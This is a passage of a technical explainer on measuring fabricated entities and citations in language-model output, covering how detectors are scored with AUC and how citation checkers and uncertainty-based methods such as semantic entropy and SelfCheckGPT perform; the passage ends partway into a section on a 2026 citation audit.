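# Measuring fabricated entities in language model outputs: detectors, AUC and its confounds

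## What a fabricated entity is and how a detector is scored

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. The result is usually fluent, but some of it can be false. Researchers call false but plausible output a hallucination. One kind of hallucination is naming a fabricated entity, which is something that does not exist. Examples include a scientist who never lived, or a journal article that has a title, authors and page numbers but that nobody wrote.

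*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) reports that the chairs of ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, queued more than 600 submissions for rejection without review because of fabricated references. Checking every name by hand takes time, so researchers build detectors. A detector is any procedure that gives an entity or a whole response a numerical score, with higher scores meaning that the item is more likely to be fabricated. Papers usually summarize a detector's quality with a single number, the AUC, which is the probability that a random fabricated item gets a higher score than a random genuine one. The meaning of the AUC depends on which items count as fabricated and on how large a piece of text the detector scores.

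### What counts as fabricated

A fabricated entity is a name, citation, date, court case or similar item in a model's output that corresponds to nothing real. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into eleven types. One of these, "Fabricated Entity", means almost the same thing, and covers new concepts, names or objects with no basis in the world. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) has a separate type for "invented" statements. In that scheme, a small edit can often fix a wrong entity or relation, but an invented entity requires deleting the passage that contains it.

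Dates fit this definition awkwardly. A date such as 9 March 1941 is a real day, so it can be wrong only as the date of something. This matters because dates, people and organisations dominate the items that Obeso, Arditi and colleagues extracted from one model's long answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025).

The same problem arises whenever a model puts a real entity into a false relation. If it writes that a chemist studied in Vienna when she studied in Prague, every name in the sentence is real but the sentence is false. Xu and colleagues have a separate type, "Fictional Attribution", for the related case of made-up claims or quotations about real people and things. Detection datasets often don't separate fabricated entities from real ones in false relations. Obeso and colleagues had a language model with web search label the entities in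 their data, and instructed it to accept an entity only if it exists and is correct in its context. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) likewise marks the town of Ramos Mejia as hallucinated where a biography wrongly gives it as a birthplace.

Some labelled items in Obeso and colleagues' data are whole phrases, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". These tend to appear when the error is in the relation rather than in any single name. The team also counted an item as hallucinated whenever the labelling model could not verify it either way. An AUC on these labels therefore measures how well a detector ranks wrong or unverifiable items, only some of which are fabricated entities in the strict sense.

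Citations raise a different difficulty, because any field of a reference can be wrong even when the paper is real. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the bibliographic entries of 931 existing papers. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries entirely right. In some incorrect entries, the author, title and venue were wrong together, which suggests that the model had substituted a different entry for the one requested. In others, only one field was wrong.

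Benchmarks differ on whether a real paper cited with wrong details counts as hallucinated. Li and colleagues count one with a wrong year, but they keep a middle category for unclear cases such as an author's nickname. *CiteAudit* (2026) also lists wrong years and wrong venues among its types of hallucination. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, is much stricter. It counts a reference only if repeated manual searches find no matching record and some of its bibliographic details are verifiably false. Under the definition given above, a real paper with a wrong year is not a fabricated entity. A real paper with an invented co-author is harder to classify because the reference points to a real paper but contains a fabricated name. The label depends on whether the detector scores the reference or the name.

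A model can also contradict a document that the user has supplied. If someone pastes in a contract dated 3 May and the model's summary gives 5 May, a reader can find the error by checking the contract alone. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls this intrinsic hallucination and uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. It excludes errors that the model learned from that data. If the training data included a hoax biography and the model repeated it, the person described would be a fabricated entity under the definition above, but the output would not be a hallucination under the *HalluLens* definition.

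In all of these cases the model introduces the error, but a user can also introduce it by asking what a nonexistent thing means or when it happened. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests this with names made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". Jung and Gonen kept only names with no match in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, asked six models about over 60,000 of them, and counted every answer other than an abstention as a hallucination. The hallucination rate was 16.2% when the question asked whether the thing exists and 33.4% when it asked what the thing means. Rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, although the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that absence from a large collection does not prove non-existence.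 Their percentages also describe how models respond to a false name supplied by a user, not how well a detector identifies names that a model has made up itself.

### The unit of scoring

Consider a short biography, invented for illustration:

> Edith Marlowe left Leeds for Durham in 1931. She studied there under Tobias Renwick-Hale. Her book *Slow Salts* won the Calloway-Brandt Medal.

Suppose Marlowe existed and the first sentence is true, but Tobias Renwick-Hale, the book *Slow Salts* and the Calloway-Brandt Medal never existed. The table marks up the text in units of four sizes, with fabricated items in bold. A token is the piece of text, often shorter than a word, that a model writes in one step. The dots show one possible division into tokens.

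| Unit | Marked-up text | Fabricated items |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Edith Marlowe left Leeds for Durham in 1931. She studied there under **Tob·ias·Ren·wick·-·Hale**. Her book **Slow·Sal·ts** won the **Call·oway·-·Br·andt·Medal**. | 15 tokens |
| Entity | Edith Marlowe, Leeds, Durham, 1931, **Tobias Renwick-Hale**, **Slow Salts**, **Calloway-Brandt Medal** | 3 of 7 |
| Sentence | Edith Marlowe left Leeds for Durham in 1931. **She studied there under Tobias Renwick-Hale. Her book Slow Salts won the Calloway-Brandt Medal.** | 2 of 3 |
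| Response | **Edith Marlowe left Leeds for Durham in 1931. She studied there under Tobias Renwick-Hale. Her book Slow Salts won the Calloway-Brandt Medal.** | 1 of 1 |

The share of scored items that are fabricated, known as the base rate, depends on the unit being scored. For the same text, it rises from three in seven when scoring entities to two in three for sentences and one in one for the whole response. A response label is enough for a filter that decides whether to show an answer, but it does not locate the error. Some researchers instead split a response into short statements, called claims, and check each one, so the result depends partly on how they split it.

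Entity labels show where the error is if people agree on where an entity begins and ends. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) examined texts that several annotators had marked for hallucinations. In 22.3% of the 6,280 pairs of markings that differed, one annotator's passages lay inside the other's. They also give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference labels cover characters, words, entities or sentences, and on the metric used with each. An AUC for entities therefore can't be compared with an AUC for responses, even for the same model writing on the same topic.

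Many detectors score each token, so researchers have to convert token scores into entity scores. Obeso and colleagues use the span-max rule, which gives an entity the highest score of any token in it. If the six tokens of "Tobias Renwick-Hale" score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4, the entity gets 0.9, whereas averaging would give 0.45. The team also trains its detectors with this rule, because a marked passage is often longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong.

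### From scores to an AUC

Suppose a detector scores all seven entities in the biography. The fabricated ones get 0.9 (Tobias Renwick-Hale), 0.6 (*Slow Salts*) and 0.4 (the medal). The genuine ones get 0.7 (Edith Marlowe), 0.3 (Durham), 0.2 (Leeds) and 0.1 (1931).

To turn these scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every item that scores at or above it. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags Renwick-Hale, *Slow Salts* and, wrongly, Edith Marlowe. Its recall, the share of fabricated items that it flags, is 2/3. Its false positive rate, the share of genuine items that it flags, is 1/4. With the threshold at 0.35, the detector also flags the medal, so recall rises to 1 while the false positive rate stays at 1/4. At 0.8, it no longer flags Edith Marlowe, but recall falls to 1/3.

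The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. In the example, the curve starts at zero on both axes, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing. It rises to a recall of 1/3, moves right to a false positive rate of 1/4, rises again to a recall of 1, and then stays flat to the right-hand edge. AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, is the area under this curve.

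The same number comes from counting pairs. Match every fabricated item with every genuine item and check which of the two scores higher:

AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (fabricated items × genuine items)

Three fabricated and four genuine entities make 12 pairs. The fabricated entity's score of 0.9 is higher than all four genuine scores. The fabricated scores of 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than three genuine scores but lower than Edith Marlowe's 0.7. So 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 of the 12 pairs are correctly ordered, which gives an AUC of 0.83.

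The area under the curve gives the same answer. Each genuine entity takes up a quarter of the plot's width, and the height of the curve over that quarter is the share of fabricated entities that score higher than it. The height is 1/3 over Edith Marlowe's quarter and 1 over the other three, so the total area is 1/12 + 9/12, or 10/12.

An AUC of 1.0 means that every fabricated item scores higher than every genuine one, so some threshold separates the two groups without error. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average. A detector that gives every item the same score also gets 0.5, because each tie counts as half. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score genuine items higher than fabricated ones, so reversing the scores would improve it. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all seven scores by ten would leave the AUC at 0.83, although a threshold of 0.5 would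 then flag nothing.

Using a detector requires choosing one threshold, so some papers also report recall at a fixed false positive rate. Obeso and colleagues fix the rate at 10% and write the result R@0.1. In the example, 10% of four genuine entities is less than one, so none can be flagged and the threshold has to be above Edith Marlowe's 0.7. Only Renwick-Hale, one of the three fabricated entities, scores above that threshold, so R@0.1 is 1/3, even though the detector's AUC is 0.83.

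### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about what a detector's score can be based on. Some check each entity against outside records such as library catalogues and web pages, because a sentence that mentions a book cannot establish that the book exists. Others hold that the text is enough, especially if the model answers the same question several times, since it may well give an invented supervisor a new name each time. A third group trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it writes), expecting these to differ when the model is inventing. Sceptics of both text-based and activation-based detectors object that high scores mostly reflect unfamiliar names and particular wording, so that an obscure but real chemist like Edith Marlowe looks fabricated. Published AUC figures can decide between these views only if it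 is clear what the AUC leaves out, how much of it a detector could get from response length alone, and whether the detector still works on text from models not used to develop it.

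## The view that only outside records can settle whether an entity exists

Whether *Slow Salts* exists depends on whether anyone published it. Suppose someone did, but after the language model's training data had been collected. The model would have written the same biography, with the same internal activations, if nobody had published the book. A detector that uses only the text or the activations must give the title the same score in both cases, but a search of a library catalogue can distinguish them. This is the strongest argument for the view that existence is a fact about the world and that a detector therefore has to look it up.

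This view suits citations best. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose them for an audit of 111 million references in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* because a cited work either exists or does not. An invented reference may also be hard to recognize from its wording, since models combine real authors' names, plausible titles and well-known venues (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *GhostCite*). Even Obeso and colleagues, who train probes, rely on web lookups for their labels.

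A detector can still be useful without settling whether each item exists. It can get a high AUC if invented names usually differ from real ones in some way it can detect. The argument from *Slow Salts* shows that such a detector must sometimes be wrong, but not how often.

### How a citation checker works

CiteTracer, the checker that Li and colleagues built, first extracts the references from a paper. If the paper is a PDF, software transcribes the page images and finds each entry in the reference list. A language model then compares the transcription with the image, rejoins entries that run over a column or page break, and splits each entry into fields such as title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and identifiers. If a real title is misread at this stage, it can look fabricated because no database contains the misread version. Fixed parsing rules alone got 85.6% of author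 fields right, and adding a language model raised this to 98.2%.

CiteTracer then looks for a matching record, starting with the sources that take the least work to check. It checks a store of known references, which begins as a copy of the computer science bibliography DBLP, and follows any link in the reference itself. If these don't confirm the reference, it queries eight bibliographic databases at once, including Crossref, PubMed and Semantic Scholar, and finally searches the web. The search stops once the evidence supports calling the reference genuine.

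To compare a reference with a record, CiteTracer ignores differences in capitals and punctuation, expands known abbreviations and marks each field as matching, conflicting or missing. If one record matches every field, CiteTracer accepts the reference. Otherwise, a language model judges whether the remaining differences are harmless. CiteVerifier, the checker in *GhostCite*, compares only titles, so it would accept a real paper with an invented co-author. It calculates similarity from the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other, and rejects a reference if the best match scores 0.9 or lower. This threshold allows a difference of about one or two words in a long title.

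The last step is to rule on ambiguous cases, for which Li and colleagues use 12 codes in three classes:

| Class | Codes |
|---|---|
| Real | exact match; harmless formatting difference; author list shortened with "et al." |
| Hallucinated | wrong title; wrong authors; wrong venue; wrong year; wrong identifier; wrong minor detail, such as page numbers |
| Potential | variant of an author's name, such as "Kate" for "Katherine"; non-academic source; minor detail that no database records |

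A page number counts as hallucinated if a database lists a different one, but only as potentially hallucinated if no database lists one.

### What CiteTracer's 97.1% measures

Li and colleagues made their main test set by altering real references. For most codes, a language model proposed a specific change, such as a wrong year or a nonexistent co-author, and left the rest of the entry alone. After checks, the team kept 2,450 of 3,100 entries: 1,023 real, 271 potential and 1,156 hallucinated. CiteTracer gave the correct code to 2,379 of them, or 97.1%, with the three codes for real references counted as one. Each hallucinated entry has an error in only one field, so many still point to a real paper, and this figure partly measures how well CiteTracer notices small errors.

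The team also collected 957 references that conference chairs had identified as fabricated in rejected submissions, 807 from ICLR 2026 and 150 from an unnamed conference. CiteTracer labelled 929 of them as hallucinated and the other 28 as potential. Its recall was therefore 97.1%, which coincidentally equals its accuracy on the synthetic set, a mixture of real and altered references.

A program that flagged every reference would have 100% recall on those 957. The set contains no genuine references, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate or an AUC.

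CiteTracer wrongly called 34 of the synthetic set's 1,023 genuine references hallucinated (3.3%) when it read them from BibTeX, a text format that already separates the fields. When it read them from PDFs, it got 69 of 1,015 wrong (6.8%). Both rates may be too low. The team drew the genuine references from bibliographic databases, mostly Crossref and DBLP, which CiteTracer also searches, and confirmed that each one appeared in at least one public source. The test therefore leaves out genuine works that the databases lack, the ones a checker is most likely to reject by mistake.

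### Fabrication rates and false alarms

Xu, Qiu and colleagues used CiteVerifier to measure how often models invent references. They asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. The requests should have produced 375,440 references, but some output was badly formatted, so the team could check only 331,809. CiteVerifier rejected 50.3% of these. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek's model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The team checked 400 accepted and 400 rejected references by hand, and agreed with CiteVerifier on all the accepted ones and 392 of the rejected ones.

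On published papers, however, most of CiteVerifier's flags were false alarms. The team ran it on 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at eight conferences, and 2,530 flagged citations remained after they removed text-extraction errors. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these. Of the flagged citations, 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to non-academic sources such as websites, and 739 were invalid, including 603 that nobody could trace. CiteVerifier had wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand citations, but these still outnumbered the invalid ones it caught because fabricated citations were so rare.

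These results give little information about how many fabricated citations it missed. The team checked 400 accepted citations and found none invalid, but that is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. Across 2.2 million citations, that rate would mean roughly 16,000 missed errors.

*CiteAudit* provides two test sets of genuine and fake references. The generated set contains 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 fakes made by altering real ones. The real-world set contains 2,889 genuine references and 467 fakes found in real manuscripts and scholarly records. *CiteAudit*'s own checker was 96.6% accurate on the generated set and 94.9% on the real-world set, while GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 55.9%. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the generated set as fake, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set.

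The commercial checker GPTZero caught 72.4% of the fakes in both the generated and real-world sets, and the team argues from this that its generated fakes resemble real ones. The comparison omits genuine references, which GPTZero wrongly flagged 17.4% of the time in the generated set and 47.0% in the real-world set. The generated set may reproduce some features of real fakes, but it makes false alarms look much rarer.

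Independent testing also found many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems in the other 33. Each checker wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 verified references. The table compares some of these results with those developers reported for their own checkers.

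| Checker | Tested by | Test references | Fabricated or wrong references caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | Li and colleagues | Synthetic, BibTeX | 99.8% | 3.3% |
| CiteTracer | Li and colleagues | Rejected submissions | 97.1% | None in the set |
| CiteAudit | *CiteAudit* | Generated | 97.1% | 3.8% |
| CiteAudit | *CiteAudit* | Real-world | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Hallucinator | Li and colleagues | Synthetic, BibTeX | 24.5% | 3.0% |
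| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | Three documents | 87.9% | 39.4% |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | Three documents | 97.0% | 50.7% |

The results for Hallucinator, an open-source tool, depend heavily on the test set. It bases its verdict on title and author, so it missed most of the synthetic references with errors in other fields. The sample of 104 is small, and the percentages for genuine references could change considerably with other documents. Still, the results give no reason to expect the low false positive rates from developers' tests to hold for ordinary reference lists.

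Asking a language model whether a reference was valid worked worse than any of these procedures. Xu, Qiu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references to judge, with web search switched on, and average accuracy was 38%. Baidu's ERNIE did best, at 56%, but only by rejecting almost everything, including 44 of the valid references. The team enabled search through an outside interface and notes that this may not have activated the models' full search tools.

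### Why checkers report accuracy and F1

Most checkers end with a verdict, because an editor has to accept a reference or query it. A yes-or-no verdict does not rank the references within each group, so it gives a single point on the ROC plot where a scoring detector gives a curve. Developers therefore usually report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, or F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are really fabricated:

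F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed fabrications)

Accuracy and F1 both depend on the share of fake references in the test set. On the real-world set from *CiteAudit*, a program that accepted every reference would be 86.1% accurate, which is better than all seven systems the paper compared with its own checker. That program's F1 would be zero because it would catch no fakes. The F1 of the paper's own checker fell from 0.959 on the generated set to 0.838 on the real-world set, although its recall and false positive rate each changed by only about two percentage points. Most of the fall comes from the smaller share of fakes, which was 41% in the generated set and 14% in the real-world set.

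It is possible to calculate an AUC from verdicts by treating "fake" as a score of 1 and "real" as 0. Any fabricated and genuine reference with the same verdict then form a tie, which counts half, and the formula becomes:

AUC = (1 + recall − false positive rate) ÷ 2

On the real-world set, this gives 0.95 for the *CiteAudit* checker and 0.65 for GPT-5.2. These figures do not depend on the base rate, but each covers only the one threshold built into that system's verdicts. A checker that reported a graded score might do better or worse.

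Some checkers already calculate such a score and then discard it. CiteVerifier's title similarity could rank references from most to least suspicious, and if each reference also had an independent label, an AUC could be calculated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) keeps a little more of the score by dividing most unmatched references at a match score of 25%. It treats those above as probable parsing errors and those below as probable inventions.

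### Cost, missing records and misused sources

Critics object that outside lookups are slow and expensive. CiteTracer handles about one reference every two seconds, even when it checks many in parallel, so a list of 50 takes more than a minute and a half. Defenders reply that this is acceptable for a journal or conference. *Phantom References* (Russinovich et al., 2026) reports a cost of about $0.04 per paper for one conference-scale scan. Li and colleagues found that simple matching rules settled 61.7% of their synthetic references without a language model. The delay is harder to accept in a chat, where a model may name dozens of people and places in one answer and the user reads it as it appears.

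For references, it may be better to prevent fabrication than to detect it. In the system that Szeider (2026) describes in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, a language model searches DBLP, but a separate program copies the chosen record into the bibliography, so the model never rewrites it. In three experiments using deliberately vague descriptions of 104 papers, the system returned a perfect record for 82.7% of them on average, against 28.2% for a model with ordinary web search. It corrupted no records. Copying a record guarantees that the cited work is in the database, but the system still chose the wrong paper 15.7% of the time.

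Incomplete databases are a more serious problem for the view. Finding a record is good evidence that a work exists, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody indexed it. If the databases cover 97% of genuine works, a checker that treats every work without a record as fabricated will flag at least 3% of genuine works, however well it parses and matches. These errors will mainly affect obscure works, such as articles in small or non-English journals.

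In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, many references went unmatched for ordinary reasons. Their first search left 4.9% of references unmatched. Removing non-academic sources reduced this to 2.33%, and extracting titles more carefully reduced it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the rest. Because some genuine references would still be unmatched, they compared the unmatched rate with the rate before language models came into wide use and attributed only the increase to hallucination. By August 2025 the increase ranged from 0.21% of references on the biology archive bioRxiv to 1.91% on the social science archive SSRN. This comparison corrects the estimated total for gaps in the databases, provided that those gaps have stayed about the same over time, but an editor cannot use it to identify which unmatched references are fabricated.

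For individual references, a person usually checks each flag. *Testing Our Foundations* found 239 candidate references with no title match, then removed those with a credible publication record and had a second reviewer search for the others. GPTZero, which sells its checker, scanned 300 ICLR submissions and flagged 90, and human checkers confirmed a hallucinated reference in 50 of those. According to Fortune (2026), GPTZero also had a person verify every flagged citation in its later study of papers from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. These procedures still rely on outside records, but they treat a missing record as a reason to investigate.

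Databases can also list works that do not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a Google Scholar entry for a supposed 2024 conference paper and reports finding the paper nowhere else. Xu, Qiu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited a real paper under the same wrong title, and traced the error to the "cite" button on a conference website. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing a work with the same title, so their method would pass an invented reference that enough authors had copied. They also found that entries known only from other papers' reference lists have become more common since 2024.

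These difficulties are greater outside academic publishing. Papers have titles, identifiers and several overlapping indexes, but no register lists every university supervisor or minor prize. A search that finds nothing on Tobias Renwick-Hale is weak evidence that he never lived. The argument that a detector must consult records is therefore much stronger for citations than for the people, places and dates that make up most of a biography.

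The remaining objection is that a real work may not contain what the writer attributes to it. Zhao and colleagues describe this as more common than invented titles and harder to detect. A defender of lookups can reply that an existence check should accept such a reference because the work is not fabricated, but the check doesn't show whether the sentence citing it is true.

Earlier fact-checkers checked whether whole statements were true. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a response into short claims, each containing one piece of information, and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, in which a language model splits the response into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, searches Google, and judges whether the results support it. For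 the biography in the previous section, the claims might include "Edith Marlowe wrote *Slow Salts*" and "*Slow Salts* won the Calloway-Brandt Medal".

Splitting an output into claims and checking each one can catch a real book credited with a prize it never won, but the claims are new sentences, so the position of the error in the original text is lost. A claim can fail because the book is invented, because the prize is invented, or because both are real and the book never won. One invented book can also make several claims fail, so the number of failed claims is not the number of fabricated entities. To calculate an AUC for entities, someone would have to trace each failed claim back to the original words and decide which names, if any, were invented.

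## The view that the text and repeated samples are enough

The main argument for detectors that use only a language model's output is that repeated samples can help show whether an answer was a guess. No register lists the people who supervised Edith Marlowe, but a reader could ask the model about them again in ten fresh conversations. If it names ten different supervisors, the first answer was probably a guess. If it gives the same name every time, it probably learned that name somewhere. A real person or book usually appears in the training data under one name, so the model tends to repeat it, but an invented name has no such source and can change from one answer to the next.

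Another argument is that fabricated items look different from real ones. An invented reference might list fewer authors or carry a more recent date, and a classifier can learn such patterns. Neither approach needs a database, so a detector using either one can score minor people and places that no catalogue covers.

How well these differences separate invented entities from genuine ones varies a great deal from one score to another.

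### Token probability and entropy

The scores that take the least computation use the probabilities that a model calculates as it writes. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. A likelihood score is −log p, where p is the probability of the token that appeared, so an unlikely token gets a high score. With base-2 logarithms, a token with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 and a token with a probability of 1/16 scores 4.

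Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the possible tokens v, whichever one it then writes:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The entropy is 2 bits if four tokens each have a probability of 1/4, and 0 if one token has a probability of 1.

Suppose a model has written "She studied there under" and has no information about Marlowe's supervisor. It may spread its probability over hundreds of first names, so both scores are high at the first token of "Tobias". But once it has written "Tobias Ren", it may give "wick" a probability close to 1. The later tokens of an invented name can therefore get low scores because they complete a familiar surname.

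The opposite error is also common, because token scores rise with uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about facts. After "Marlowe left Leeds", a model may spread probability across "for", "to" and "in" even when it has no uncertainty about where she went.

### Comparing repeated answers

Researchers proposed several ways around this problem in 2023 by comparing whole answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers to one question spread over different meanings. Their method samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model usually makes this judgement. The entropy formula then applies to the groups:

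Semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, which in the simplest version is the share of answers in that group. The table shows ten invented answers to each of two questions about Marlowe.

| Question | Ten answers grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Where did she go after Leeds? | Durham (9), Manchester (1) | 0.47 |
| Who supervised her at Durham? | Tobias Renwick-Hale (4), Arthur Pell (2), four other names (1 each) | 2.32 |

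For the supervisor, the group with probability 0.4 contributes 0.53 to the total, the group with probability 0.2 contributes 0.46, and the four groups with probability 0.1 contribute 1.33 together. The grouping matters because the nine answers that name Durham could all be worded differently, such as "Durham University" or "She moved to Durham". An entropy calculated from exact wordings would then be 3.32, the maximum for ten answers, even though nine of them agree.

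SelfCheckGPT, also from 2023, applies the same idea to longer text. It samples more responses to the original prompt and checks how well they support each sentence of the first response. In one version, a language model answers yes or no to whether each sample supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the average is the sentence's score. If only two of ten samples support the sentence about Renwick-Hale, it scores 0.8. The method needs no token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models that do not expose them. However, it scores whole sentences, so it does not show which name in a sentence is invented.

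In the same year, Agrawal and colleagues developed a method for detecting fabricated references. They asked the model indirect questions about a paper, such as who wrote it, in several separate conversations, because a model that has just made up a title may also answer yes when asked whether the paper exists. The model will tend to name the same authors each time if the paper is real and was in its training data, but the lists are likely to differ if it made up the title, because it has to make up the authors too. The detector's score depends on how much the lists overlap.

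Indirect questions test one entity at a time, which locates the error but requires more queries. Asking ten questions about each of the seven entities in Marlowe's biography would add 70 queries. Obeso and colleagues object more generally that earlier detection methods either work only for short factual questions or require resource-intensive verification.

All of these methods can also fail because a model's samples can agree on a false answer. If the training data included a hoax biography, the model could name the same nonexistent supervisor in every conversation. Samples can also disagree when none of the answers is fabricated. A model asked to name a chemist who studied at Durham could give ten different answers, all of them real people. Repeated sampling works best when a question has one right answer and nothing leads the model to repeat the same wrong one.

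Researchers first tested these three methods on models that are now several generations old. More recent studies give a better idea of how well output alone can rank individual entities and citations.

### Token scores on HalluEntity

In *HalluEntity*, the published version of their preprint on uncertainty scores, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built a test set from 157 GPT-3.5 biographies and lists of short claims that the FActScore project had already checked. GPT-4o used these lists to divide each biography into entities and label them, and the team corrected the results by hand. The set contains 18,785 entities, 15% of them labeled as hallucinated.

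"Entity" has an unusually broad meaning here, covering names, verbs, phrases and even words such as "he" and "on", which the team labelled as genuine. A detector can therefore raise its AUC by giving low scores to words that could hardly be fabricated.

The preprint compares five scores, all calculated for tokens and then averaged over each entity. Likelihood and entropy work as described above. The other three try to remove uncertainty that has nothing to do with facts:

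- Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) looks at the ten likeliest alternatives to a token. It keeps those that mean the same thing or contradict it, and calculates how much of their combined probability supports the original meaning.
- Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) multiplies a token's likelihood score by how much the meaning of the sentence changes when the token is removed.
- Focus gives every token outside a set of keywords a score of zero. For keywords, it combines likelihood with entropy after adjusting for how common each word is. It then adds uncertainty from earlier tokens, using the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly one token draws on another.

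Focus uses attention weights, which are internal to the model, so it is not strictly a text-only method. The table gives Yeh and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B and the range of AUCs across all 17 models they tried. It also includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which ignores genuine items that are correctly left unflagged. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.15, the base rate.

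| Score | AUC, Llama 3 8B | AUC, all 17 models | AUPRC, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.568 | 0.541–0.619 | 0.168 |
| Entropy | 0.571 | 0.543–0.656 | 0.180 |
| CCP | 0.565 | 0.555–0.571 | 0.247 |
| SAR | 0.672 | 0.653–0.705 | 0.269 |
| Focus | 0.784 | 0.744–0.785 | 0.404 |

The first two scores are barely better than chance. CCP has a similar AUC, and for 16 of the 17 models, the threshold that gave it the best F1 flagged every entity in the set. Larger models did not help much. With Focus, for example, Llama 3 70B got an AUC of 0.779, slightly below the 8B version's.

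None of the 17 models wrote the biographies, so these scores measure how improbable GPT-3.5's text is under a different model. This is a fair test of a detector that receives text from an unknown source, but a weaker test of whether a model is less certain when it fabricates, because the scores don't use GPT-3.5's own probabilities.

Hallucination rates also vary by the kind of word. About 31% of proper nouns, 34% of other nouns and 36% of numbers were in hallucinated entities, compared with 12% of prepositions and similar words. The rate for personal names was only 13%, probably because the prompts supplied the name of each biography's subject. The published rates imply that a rule flagging every noun, proper noun, adjective and number, with no knowledge of the facts, would flag roughly 69% of hallucinated words and 41% of genuine ones, for an AUC of about 0.64. This is higher than the AUCs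 of likelihood, entropy and CCP for Llama 3 8B, though the comparison is rough because the 0.64 is for words rather than entities.

Focus benefits from the same pattern because it ignores most function words. It caught most hallucinated names but also flagged many genuine ones. In a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, it gave high scores to "American" and to the film *A Bronx Tale*, both correct. SAR makes the opposite mistake. It gave a low score to an incorrect mention of the town of Santa Cruz because, by SAR's measure, removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" hardly changed the meaning of the sentence.

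Errors also become more common towards the end of a sentence. Hallucinated entities accounted for 9% of the first six words, 25% of those in the middle and 36% of the last six. Likelihood tends to rise through the sentence too, because each additional word makes the next one easier to predict. A likelihood-based detector therefore raised more false alarms near the start of sentences and missed more errors near the end. By carrying uncertainty forward, Focus missed fewer errors near the end but raised more false alarms there.

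All five scores did badly where errors were rare. In the 54 biographies with less than 10% of entities hallucinated, even the best threshold gave an F1 of only about 0.2. Readers most need help with these biographies, because a mostly accurate one gives them little reason for suspicion.

Even so, the best text-based AUC is close to those of systems that can consult evidence. In *Enoki*, Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) tested a system that extracts short facts from each HalluEntity biography and checks them against a reference text. Its best version had an AUC of 0.797, hardly above the 0.784 for Focus, but its AUPRC was 0.551, compared with 0.404 for Focus. GPT-5.2, given the same reference text but no special training, had an AUC of 0.776 and an AUPRC of 0.366. Rykov and colleagues did not run Focus themselves, so small differences may come from how each team prepared the data. The large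 gap in AUPRC still suggests that evidence makes the flags considerably more precise, which the AUCs alone would not show.

### Agreement between models and between runs

A 2026 audit tests repeated samples on a much larger scale. Its author asked ten commercial models for references on 101 topics in structural engineering, language technology and AI, biomedicine, and climate science. The author used one prompt for influential papers and another for recent advances, and ran each three times. The full data set contains 69,557 citations. The models included GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, two versions of Llama 4 and two of Claude Haiku, but the audit excluded the largest models and those specialized in reasoning.

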